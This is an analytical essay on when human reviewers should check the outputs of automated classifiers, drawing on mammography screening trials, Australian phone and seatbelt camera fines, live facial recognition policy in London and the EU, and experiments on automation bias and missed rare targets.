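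The radiologists also often disagreed with the software. It labelled about 1 per cent of examinations as extra-high risk, and the researchers told the radiologists to call those women back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists called back only 38.9 per cent of these women. If they had followed the label every time, many more healthy women would have received a frightening letter and had further tests.

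The trial leaves some doubt about why more cancers were found in the AI group. That group had the graded reading, the risk scores and the marks together, and the marks may account for much of the increase. The radiologists were mostly experienced, all the readings took place at one unit, and the trial used one brand each of software and X-ray machine.

It also compared one reader with two, and did not test having no reader. A radiologist looked at every woman's examination, however low its score, whereas Queensland's classifier discards 98.7 per cent of its assessments without anyone seeing them. The Swedish researchers could also learn from a cancer registry which cancers they had missed, but no road authority has a register of the phones its cameras missed.

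MASAI also graded examinations by the likelihood of cancer, not by the harm an error would do, since a missed cancer does about as much harm at any score. In terms of the cost rule, it tested directing readers by *p* while *C* stayed roughly the same. An operator who wants to check arrests more than bird counts is directing checks by *C*, and MASAI doesn't show how much more checking the arrests should get.

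### Small errors and unreliable scores

High volume alone does not justify checking low-stakes items, because the cost of the checks grows as fast as the cost of the errors. This answers one objection to graded review, that harms too small to justify a check can add up over millions of items. With the numbers in the first table, the classifier gets 500,000 of ten million wildlife images wrong, which costs $100,000 in total. Checking all the images would cost $500,000 and prevent $90,000 of that harm.

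The objection is stronger when the errors all go the same way. Suppose the cameras take 1,000 pictures of a rare wildcat and the classifier labels 400 of them as domestic cats. The recorded number of wildcat pictures falls by 40 per cent, and a government may change its protection of the species because of a false decline. Correcting any one picture would make almost no difference. Twenty cents was a reasonable estimate of the cost of a random mistake, but not of one that is part of a systematic error. Even here, reviewing every picture is a poor remedy, because an ecologist could discover the problem with far less work by checking a random sample of the pictures labelled as domestic cats.

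Unreliable scores are a more serious difficulty, because the operator usually takes *p* from the classifier itself. In the traffic fine example, a check is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above about 0.2 per cent. If the operator skips checks because the scores put that chance at 0.1 per cent, but the true figure is 2 per cent, each skipped check saves 50 cents and forgoes $4.80 of prevented harm. The reviewers won't reveal the problem either, because the rule sends them only images with low-confidence classifications, so they never see the errors made with high confidence.

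The makers of Transpara calibrated its mammography scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get a 10, but in MASAI only 7.2 per cent did. As a result, about 3,800 women had a second reader instead of about 5,300. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies of the same version found that 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers detected at screening had scored 10, but only 45 per cent of interval cancers had. More than half of the cancers that screening missed therefore had scores that would have got only one reader in MASAI.

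The scores can also change when the vendor updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one mammography system on the same kind of examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. If an operator kept the same cut-off after such an update, the system would flag somewhat more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of those they miss.

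A classifier that performs well in one place may also perform less well elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published from 2015 to 2025, estimates that when AI software is given one examination with cancer and one without, it scores the one with cancer higher about 89 per cent of the time. But the review's predicted range for a new setting is 73 to 96 per cent, and it concludes that no programme should rely on the average without testing the software on its own patients. The same caution must apply to a roadside classifier that moves from a sunny motorway to a wet city street, so an operator should measure the error rates locally before using the classifier's scores to cut back on checks.

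### Who sets the stakes

The cost rule also requires somebody to decide what an error costs, and the operator often decides this without bearing most of the cost. In Adelaide, drivers challenged only 7 per cent of parking fines. Suppose that drivers challenge wrong fines at the same rate, and that each challenge costs the operator $50 in staff time. A wrong fine then costs the operator $3.50 on average, compared with $300 for society as a whole. If *C* is $3.50, a check saves the operator about six cents, so it has no financial reason to make one. Even if drivers challenged 30 per cent of wrong fines, a check would save only 24 cents, and the operator would keep the money from everyone who paid without arguing.

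An operator can underestimate the stakes without being dishonest. In Canada, each department answers the questionnaire about its own system. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option, so one that hasn't studied the effects on the public can end up with a lower level than one that has. A rule that gave unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find out. Departments must publish the results, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review from Level II upwards. But a system that a department wrongly places at Level I doesn't get that review, which might have caught the mistake.

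A simpler problem is that the operator may not do the grading at all. A year after Queensland introduced its AI policy, the Queensland Audit Office found that the state's transport department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment of its phone and seatbelt cameras. The department had assessed some of the risks before the policy existed, but it had no central record of the AI systems it used. The department in charge of the policy had little information about how government agencies were using AI. A graded scheme works only if someone outside the operator knows which systems exist and can challenge the grades.

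The stakes can also change after the operator has assessed them. A wildlife camera that photographs deer will sometimes photograph a hiker. The ecologist discards a picture labelled "one person, 02:14", so nobody verifies the label or checks the camera's clock. If police later investigate a crime nearby, they might use the same label to place a suspect at the scene, and an error that didn't matter to the ecologist could help to convict someone.

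Checking every wildlife image in case police ask for it would be wasteful, because they will never ask for most of them. It makes more sense to check an image when someone wants to use it for a new purpose, to the standard that purpose requires. Canada's directive similarly requires departments to update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. But an image can be checked later only if the operator has kept it. If only the label survives, a court should give it very little weight, because nobody can verify it. Keeping every image avoids this problem but also makes further reuse easier, and the people in the images may object to that.

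### Uses that no amount of review would justify

The cost rule determines only whether to check an output, not whether the operator should switch the system off. *C* includes only the harm from errors, so under the rule a system that never made one would need no review, whatever its purpose. Critics of live facial recognition argue that no amount of checking can justify some uses, because they would do harm even if every match were right.

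Article 5 of the AI Act takes this approach to a short list of practices. For example, it bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage, even if people check every image. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places is less strict, with exceptions that depend partly on the stakes. A police force that relies on an exception normally also needs advance authorisation from a court or an independent authority. This means that a person approves the search before the camera scans anyone, whereas people can review outputs only after the scan.

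The UK has no such ban. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, wants the government to stop the use of live facial recognition. The group was responding to a report by London's Metropolitan Police, whose cameras had scanned more than three million people in a year. It calls the technology a mass surveillance tool that treats millions of innocent people like suspects.

A graded system can accommodate some of the group's other complaints. The group says that 80 per cent of the people wrongly flagged were Black, and better software or a higher threshold might reduce such errors. It also says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, which the police could address with a shorter watchlist. But the complaint about surveillance concerns everyone who walks past the camera. The software scans the whole crowd before an officer looks at an alert, so careful checking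 cannot undo the scanning. Adding a small privacy harm for each scan to the calculation would not help either, because the group fears that London will come to feel like "an open prison" and, as with the wildcats, no single image has that effect.

The police reply that the technology works and that its safeguards are sufficient. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court found in 2026 that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear, precise and effective safeguards. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, credits the technology with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. He says that about 80 per cent of Londoners support its use, that signs mark each deployment, and that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. He also says that there were 12 false alerts in the previous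 year and that none led to an arrest.

The arrests are a benefit, and a ban would give up at least some of them. The force does not say how many of these people its officers would have found anyway, so 2,100 is an upper limit on the number of arrests the cameras added. Even without wrongful arrests, the false alerts could have done harm, because police can stop and question people without arresting them. In October 2025, Big Brother Watch was supporting a legal challenge by a community worker whom, it says, officers had wrongly stopped and detained.

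The ruling seriously weakens the claim that the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology is unlawful. It supports the graded view insofar as the court accepted that safeguards can make an intrusive use lawful. But the court did not decide whether the policy was wise, and Parliament could still prohibit what the court allowed. The EU's legislature has largely done so, even though EU member states are bound by the same European Convention on Human Rights as the UK.

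Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, is also asking for legislation, which would restrict live facial recognition to the most serious crimes and bar private companies and other public bodies from using it. Under such a law, Parliament would decide which searches the police could run, and officers would check alerts only from those. She also wants the police to stop using the technology immediately. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) sets out her argument that nobody should be monitored without suspicion of wrongdoing, and her finding that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with higher-than-average Black populations.

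## The view that operators should answer for results instead of checking each one

On this view, a legislature would judge an operator by its system's results and let the operator decide how many outputs people check. The operator could do without reviewers if it could keep wrong fines rare without them. Otherwise, it would have to keep them or switch the system off.

Reviewers are expensive, so operators have a reason to like this view. But part of the case for it comes from a critic of government algorithms who wants human review to continue.

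### Green's argument against human oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that most research shows that people are poor at correcting algorithms. If so, he says, rules that require human checks also do harm by making bad systems look safe. An agency can answer worries about a system's errors by pointing to the person who checks it, even if nobody has shown that this person catches the errors.

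One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. He finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it changes none. The court relied on judges' discretion and so avoided asking whether the software was good enough for a courtroom.

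Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after an incorrect face-recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said: "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

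At that error rate, 96 of every 100 matches would be wrong. An officer who caught 90% of those would still pass on about ten wrong matches along with the four right ones. Green concludes that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many corrections.

That conclusion is too strict for some screening systems. Queensland's vendor rejects about 95 per cent of the classifier's flags, and the cameras are still useful because each rejection takes a few seconds and the driver never hears of it. The value of human checking depends on whether it comes before the harm and how easily the reviewer can recognise a mistake, and a phone in a photograph is usually easier to recognise than a stranger's face.

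Green would replace oversight rules with a requirement that agencies justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions. They would have to rule out some uses altogether, including police face recognition. For other uses, they would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could decide mainly or entirely by itself if the decision needs little discretion and open, rigorous tests show the software is accurate and fair. Green thinks too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. People would decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

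In the mixed cases, people would also decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only after experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Green suggests testing members of the public first, since they are quick and cheap to recruit, and then the staff who would do the work. After the launch, the agency would keep tracking how often staff overrode the software.

The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure. City departments there may not use surveillance technology until the council has discussed their reports in public and approved its use.

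Green explicitly rejects removing human oversight and letting algorithms run by themselves. He also has little faith in human review after the event, because it relies on people who have already been harmed to request it, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so. Anyone who wants to drop review because the operator is liable can use his criticism of reviewers, but they need a separate argument that liability would work better.

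### What liability would need

Refunding the drivers who complain is not enough, because the operator bears little of the cost of wrong fines when few people challenge them. If each error does harm *H* and only a share *q* of errors are discovered, the operator must pay *H* / *q* for each discovered error to bear the whole harm. If a wrong fine does $300 of harm and one wrongly fined driver in ten complains, the charge would be $3,000.

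Setting that charge requires an estimate of *q*, which complaints don't provide. An independent auditor could estimate it by checking fines that drivers did not dispute. The operator could then pay for the estimated total of wrong fines, whether or not drivers complained. The auditor has to be independent because the operator gains from a low estimate.

The operator would also have to publish its rates of both false alarms and misses. If it answered only for wrong fines, it could raise the threshold until it issued almost no wrong fines but missed most offences. That trade-off might be acceptable for seatbelt enforcement, but it would be a bad one in a search for a missing child.

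Appeals would have to be free and easy to file, and the person hearing them would need the original image. Refunds should go to everyone affected by the same fault, including those who paid without appealing. Someone outside the operator would also need the power to suspend the system, since a faulty software update could produce thousands of wrong fines before the first driver's appeal was decided.

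Even if a legislature met all these conditions, making operators answer for results would suit only harm that money can mostly repair. A driver can get the $300 back with interest, but compensation does not undo a wrongful arrest, however good the operator's yearly figures are.

### The proposal in New South Wales

The proposal by New South Wales's transport agency, Transport for NSW, to automate phone and seatbelt fines comes close to the stronger claim. WhichCar reports that it is part of the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan, alongside trials of other automated enforcement technology. The proposal had not yet gone before the state government at the time of that report, so it was not government policy.

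People currently check the images at two stages. According to iTnews' *TfNSW extends deal for mobile phone detection cameras*, the vendor's staff first review images with identifying details cropped or blurred. Transport for NSW then verifies the offences they report and sends them to Revenue NSW, which issues the fines. Full automation implies removing both checks.

*AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* gives the figures behind the reported 15 per cent rejection rate. In the first year of seatbelt enforcement, the system flagged 85,328 possible offences and the state issued 72,104 fines. Reviewers therefore rejected 13,224 cases, or 15.5 per cent. At A$423 each, fines for those cases would have totalled about A$5.6 million.

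The operator presumably chose the present threshold knowing that people would review the flags. Without reviewers, it could choose a higher one, so the share of wrong fines might be lower than 15.5 per cent. The table shows how much this could matter by dividing 10,000 flags by score, using invented numbers that add up to the reported rejection rate.

| Classifier's score | Flags | Rejected by reviewers | Accepted |
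|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 2,500 | 490 | 2,010 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,550 | 8,450 |

If the reviewers were always right and the state fined everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, 15.5 per cent of the fines would be wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, only 1 per cent would be wrong, but the state would not fine 2,510 of the 8,450 offenders. The proposal could therefore be acceptable or very bad, depending on the threshold the state chooses.

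The rate could also greatly understate how often the software alone is wrong. In Queensland and Victoria, the first reviewers reject about 95 per cent of flags, and the officials who decide on fines then reject roughly one in six or seven of the remaining cases. The New South Wales figure looks much more like the second rejection rate than the first. If the vendor's staff had already approved the 85,328 cases, the classifier's own flags contained many more mistakes than the published figures show. This is an inference from the other two states, and the article attributes all 85,328 flags to the AI system.

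Reviewers' rejections are also an imperfect guide to the classifier's errors. Reviewers may reject a blurred picture of a real offence because it would not stand up in court, and they may accept a clear picture that only appears to show an offence.

Even the yearly total is uncertain. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) cites a figure of 126,728 seatbelt infringements detected by cameras in 2024–25, from a report by the roadside assistance company NRMA. The state switched on seatbelt detection in July 2024, so 2024–25 should be the same first year. Fines cannot outnumber flags, so the two sets of figures must cover different periods or count different things.

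The NRMA report also found that 88 per cent of the camera-detected infringements were for belts worn incorrectly, and only 12 per cent for no belt at all. This is relevant to Green's question about discretion, because deciding whether a belt sits wrongly on a sleeping child or has slipped for a moment takes more judgement than deciding whether somebody is wearing one. Seatbelt fines may therefore be a poor candidate for full automation, even if the classifier classifies the images accurately.

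New South Wales also has not released data that a results-based system would need, such as rejection figures for its phone cameras and the number of camera fines that it later withdraws or that courts overturn. Like Queensland, it deletes the images that the classifier rejects, typically within an hour, so nobody can audit them later.

Measurement would have to continue after the launch, because the cameras change how people drive. Young Witness quotes the state's transport secretary as saying that the cameras caught as many as one driver in 400 using a phone when enforcement began, and about one in 1,200 in 2025. Suppose a classifier finds 90 per cent of offences and wrongly flags one lawful driver in 10,000. Among 1.2 million vehicles, it would produce 2,700 correct flags and about 120 wrong ones at the old rate of offending, and 900 correct flags and about 120 wrong ones at the new rate.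 The share of fines that were wrong would rise from about 4 per cent to 12 per cent, even though the software had not changed.

### Automated removal on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a version of this approach to online platforms. A platform may let software remove a post before any person has seen it, but it must then give the user its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision.

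The Act also includes some of the other conditions. Platforms must report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and the very largest must be independently audited every year. The smallest companies are exempt from Article 20.

Appeals work better for posts than they would for camera fines. People know what they wrote, so they can usually tell whether a removal was a mistake. A driver who gets a letter about a passenger's seatbelt may not remember the journey. The Article 20 procedure also covers some of the software's misses, because a person who reports a post can see whether it is still up and complain if the platform leaves it there. Nobody outside the system sees the pictures that a roadside camera discards, so nobody can complain about them.

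A platform can also restore a post it removed by mistake, although this does little good if the post was an invitation to a protest that has already happened. The Act is therefore a reasonable model for parking and phone fines, which can be refunded, but a poor one for a face-recognition alert that sends an officer to stop someone in the street, because the stop can't be undone.

### What Western Australia's appeals show

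Western Australia began fining drivers based on its AI cameras in October 2025. According to WhichCar, the state issued 53,890 seatbelt fines between 8 October and 17 April. In that time, 3,381 motorists asked for a review and the state cancelled 2,043 fines, about 60 per cent of those challenged. Roughly 94 per cent of all the fines drew no challenge.

Western Australia's transport department says an official assesses every image before a fine goes out, and again if the driver asks for a review. The state has therefore not tried what New South Wales is considering, and its figures show how much appeals correct after a person has already approved each fine.

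The withdrawals don't show how often the classifier was wrong, because fines can be withdrawn for several reasons. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, told a radio interviewer that the state had waived fines for people "fined in quick succession because they simply weren't aware of the technology", as Smy reports in *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*. In those cases, the picture may have shown a real offence that the state chose to forgive.

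Freeman (2026), the opposition's road safety spokeswoman, says in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* that a significant number of the withdrawn fines concerned passengers, including children and people with disabilities, whose belts were allegedly not on correctly. She adds that police prosecutors had abandoned hundreds of disputed cases because they saw "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction. Freeman has a political interest in making the programme look bad, but she had asked the police minister how many cases were being dropped and why, and she says he replied that the question was too complex to answer.

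A fine can be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the software. For example, the classifier may correctly detect a belt under the arm of a passenger who has a medical reason for wearing it there. Without a breakdown of the 2,043 withdrawals, nobody can say how many came from misread images, how many from missing context and how many from leniency.

Whitby drew a stronger conclusion from the same figures. He said that because drivers had overturned fewer than 4 per cent of the fines, most people were paying and "realise that they're doing the wrong thing". His conclusion follows only if almost everyone with a wrong fine challenged it. The table shows how many fines would have been wrong if fewer people did, assuming that every withdrawn fine was wrong and that every challenge to a wrong fine succeeded.

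| Share of wrongly fined drivers who challenge | Wrong fines | Share of all 53,890 fines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,043 | 3.8% |
| Half | 4,086 | 7.6% |
| One in five | 10,215 | 19% |
| One in ten | 20,430 | 38% |

If only a quarter of the withdrawals were for real mistakes, every figure in the last two columns would be a quarter as large. The appeals are therefore consistent with a wrong-fine rate of 1 per cent or one many times higher. Critics who cite the 60 per cent success rate make the opposite error to the minister's. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so their success rate is weak evidence about the 94 per cent who did not.

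A wrongly fined driver might have good reasons to pay. A seatbelt fine in Western Australia starts at A$550, and 4X4 Australia reports that the authorities warned of waits of up to 20 business days for a reply to a review request. If the review fails, the driver can go to court, where a lawyer may cost more than the fine. Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer, says in WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow* that drivers have no transparent way to find out how thoroughly anyone reviewed their picture. His firm earns money from such disputes, but he is right that a driver who can't judge the quality of the check can't easily judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

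Drivers can also lose evidence when a fine arrives late. Adelaide's camera fines can take up to two weeks to arrive by post, according to techAU, while a driver who finds a ticket on the windscreen can photograph the signs and the position of the car. In November 2026, South Australia's premier proposed that council parking inspectors should normally have to leave a ticket on the car or hand it to the driver. Councils could keep the software, but an inspector would have to be there. South Australia is considering more human involvement in parking fines, while New South Wales is considering less for phone and seatbelt offences.

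The wait for a reply also makes appeals too slow to be the warning that triggers a suspension. Western Australia's cameras produced about 280 seatbelt fines a day. If a new fault appeared and the first affected driver appealed at once, the state could issue nearly 8,000 more fines in the 20 business days before it replied.

The repeat fines are nevertheless a good argument for judging results. Suppose a driver's daughter always puts the belt under her arm on the way to school. The camera photographs them on five mornings, and the first letter arrives the following week. A reviewer who checks each picture will correctly approve all five, and the family will owe at least A$2,750 before it has had a chance to change the habit. Checking each picture more carefully would not prevent this, because someone has to look at the fines together to notice that the letters come too late.

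If the state accepts that drivers should not pay for fines issued before they knew of the first one, it can use the same records to find and refund everyone in that position. Freeman asks what the government will say to those who simply paid and now see others have identical fines withdrawn. An operator that answered for results would owe them refunds even if they had not asked.

### Robodebt and speed cameras

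Critics of automated fines in Australia often compare them with Robodebt, a federal scheme that issued automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. WhichCar reports that opponents of the New South Wales proposal, which would remove checks by trained staff, fear a repeat of the scheme, which the Federal Court later deemed unlawful. In 2019, when the state's phone cameras were new, Information Age's *Phone detection cameras switched on in NSW* suggested that those checks would make the programme more feasible than Robodebt.

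The comparison has also reached Western Australia, where people do check the images. 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) quotes Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, who says the cameras have triggered roughly 85,000 fines even though 98 per cent of people in the state wear their seatbelts properly. Both figures can be true, because 2 per cent of several million journeys involves a lot of people. Taylor's better point is that people are fined for "very human things", such as a passenger handing a dummy to a baby or letting the sash slip for a moment. This is an objection to what the law forbids and how strictly the state enforces it, and a perfectly accurate classifier would make the problem worse.

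Robodebt itself failed differently, because its rule was wrong. The scheme averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and on benefits. A clerk who checked the sum would have found it correct, so reviewing each debt under the same rule would not have helped. A requirement to justify the method before using it might have.

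A camera fine has better evidence behind it than a Robodebt demand did, because a driver or a magistrate can look at the photograph. But in both cases the state sends out demands in bulk, and people who receive one by mistake have to prove the mistake or pay. Dropping the human check would increase the number of such people unless the operator raised the classifier's threshold far enough to compensate.

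Defenders of phone-detection cameras compare them with speed cameras. South Australia's Think Road Safety tells drivers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the cameras will feel much like speed and red-light cameras, but also promises that people will verify what the AI detects. In a submission published by the NSW Parliament, Transport for NSW argued for the cameras on the ground that automated detection, along with police on the road, had been critical in deterring speeding and red-light offences. Chadi Chalhoub, the agency's executive director of transport safety, says in WhichCar's *New speed camera roll-out defended amid ‘revenue raising’ accusations* that camera enforcement is one of the most effective ways to make roads safer.

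The fall in phone offences in New South Wales fits this argument, but it is evidence for using cameras, not for dropping human checks of their pictures. Cameras may deter drivers just as much when people review the pictures.

The speed-camera comparison is weaker on accuracy. A speed camera measures a physical quantity, and an engineer can test it by driving past at a known speed. If the device is accurate to within 2 km/h, the state can ignore any reading less than 2 km/h over the limit. A phone classifier interprets a picture, and its score of 0.9 has no unit that the law recognises. Checking whether it is right requires knowing what the driver was holding. A test as good as the one for speed cameras would need volunteers to drive past with phones, wallets and empty hands, on wet nights as well as sunny afternoons.

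## Do human checkers catch the classifier's mistakes?

The case for human review depends largely on whether reviewers notice errors. Psychologists have measured how often they do, mostly using faces, X-rays and cluttered pictures rather than photographs of drivers. The results are discouraging on the whole, but reviewers do much better under some arrangements than others.

### Rare things are easy to miss

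Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The tools were no better hidden when they were rare, but people had got used to finding nothing.

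The effect also occurs with faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared pairs of photographs, as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport photo. Participants missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed two different people, and nearly half of them when a tenth of the pairs did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

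People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, or because they want stronger evidence before they say yes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a third explanation, that people's attention drifts. They tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays.

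The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reliably rejects pictures of wallets, which the classifier often mistakes for phones, might therefore still approve a picture of something it mistakes for a phone only once a year.

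For a reviewer checking flags, the rare target in these experiments corresponds to a real offence when nearly all the flags are wrong, and to a classifier mistake when nearly all of them are right. Improving the classifier therefore makes its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

### Matching strangers' faces

People recognise their friends easily and tend to assume they would be equally good with strangers. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested that assumption on staff of the Australian Passport Office, who use face recognition to find people applying for a second passport under another name. The software compares an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and shows the eight most similar faces. An officer then decides whether the applicant is among them.

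The researchers built test lists in the same way and placed an old photograph of the applicant in half of them. Participants had 18 seconds for each list. The 24 officers who check such lists in their daily work were right 48.1 per cent of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6 per cent. Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50 per cent without catching any fraud.

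These scores are low partly because the software searches a huge collection for the faces that look most like the applicant, so the seven or eight wrong candidates are all lookalikes. The photographs were also taken years apart. In a companion test, students were right on 45 per cent of the lists for adults but only 39 per cent of those for children, whose faces had changed over about six years. This suggests that checkers would struggle in a search for a child who has been missing for a long time.

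Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, did much better, at 69.1 per cent. They missed the applicant about as often as the others did, but were much less likely to pick the wrong person. Avoiding that mistake is the more important skill for police work, because it can lead to an arrest. The examiners had more training, but they may also have had a talent for the task, so it is unclear why they did better.

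Individual officers scored between 20 and 85 per cent, and those who had been in the job longest were no more accurate than recent recruits. People who check faces for a living rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little to learn from. An operator who wants good face reviewers would do better to test applicants than to ask about their experience. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* went on to study how to choose such staff.

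The real task may be even harder than the test, because officers almost never see a true match. Half of the test lists contained one, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

### When the software has already given an answer

A reviewer of flagged footage knows the software's verdict before looking at the picture. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of this knowledge on 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they later excluded. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw the pairs without labels. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed that the label came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave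 no information about the correct answer.

When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers who saw no label wrongly judged them to be the same person 19 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent with the label "same person" and 17 per cent with "different people". The labels also affected how often volunteers recognised a true match, which was 72 per cent of the time with "same person" and 66 per cent with "different people".

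Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what had changed. The theory treats a person rather like a classifier, who forms an impression of how similar two faces are and says "same" if it is above some internal threshold. A "same person" label lowered the volunteers' threshold, so they accepted less similar faces as a match. Distraction would have made them worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones, but they could still do this as well as before.

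Volunteers were as easily swayed by a human's supposed decision as by a computer's, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone. So a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a case probably has a lower threshold for approving it too.

The labels in that experiment were worthless, but real software is usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) therefore tested advice that was correct 92.3 per cent of the time, and told participants how accurate it was. The 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether they matched. They then saw the software's answer and could change their own, but could not look at the faces again.

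The participants' accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent with the software's advice. They changed 1,513 wrong answers to right ones after correct advice, and 138 right answers to wrong ones after incorrect advice. The advice helped them, but the result is poor for anyone relying on them to supervise the software, which alone would have got 92.3 per cent right, because they overruled many of its correct answers. Those who had been guessing were about five times as likely to switch to a wrong answer as those who had said "definitely".

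This test was hard for the participants because they were untrained, could no longer see the faces, and had to catch errors that the researchers had created by reversing the software's answers on six of the pairs that were hardest for the software. Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs, and told participants that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar ones. No participant matched its perfect score, though they could have done so by agreeing with it every time.

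Radiologists also follow wrong advice, even though they are better trained than the volunteers in these experiments. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

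| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These error rates should not be applied to clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. A radiologist could also be counted as wrong for choosing a neighbouring category, which is less serious than missing a cancer.

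In a study published in July 2026, ten readers from England's breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Of the cancers the software missed, the readers detected 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent when they could see that it had marked nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

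The readers looked at the missed cancers almost as often with the software as without it (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47). This small difference is unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points. The readers probably saw much the same things but judged them less suspicious with the software, which would agree with what Howard and colleagues found for faces.

When the software wrongly marked healthy cases, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of them with AI and 21 per cent without, the opposite of what we would expect if they blindly obeyed it. The software showed a score next to each mark, sometimes as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that would otherwise have worried them. A flag that somebody can examine seems to be less dangerous than a missing one, because it shows the reviewer where to look for the mistake.

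False flags mislead inexperienced checkers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without its help and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

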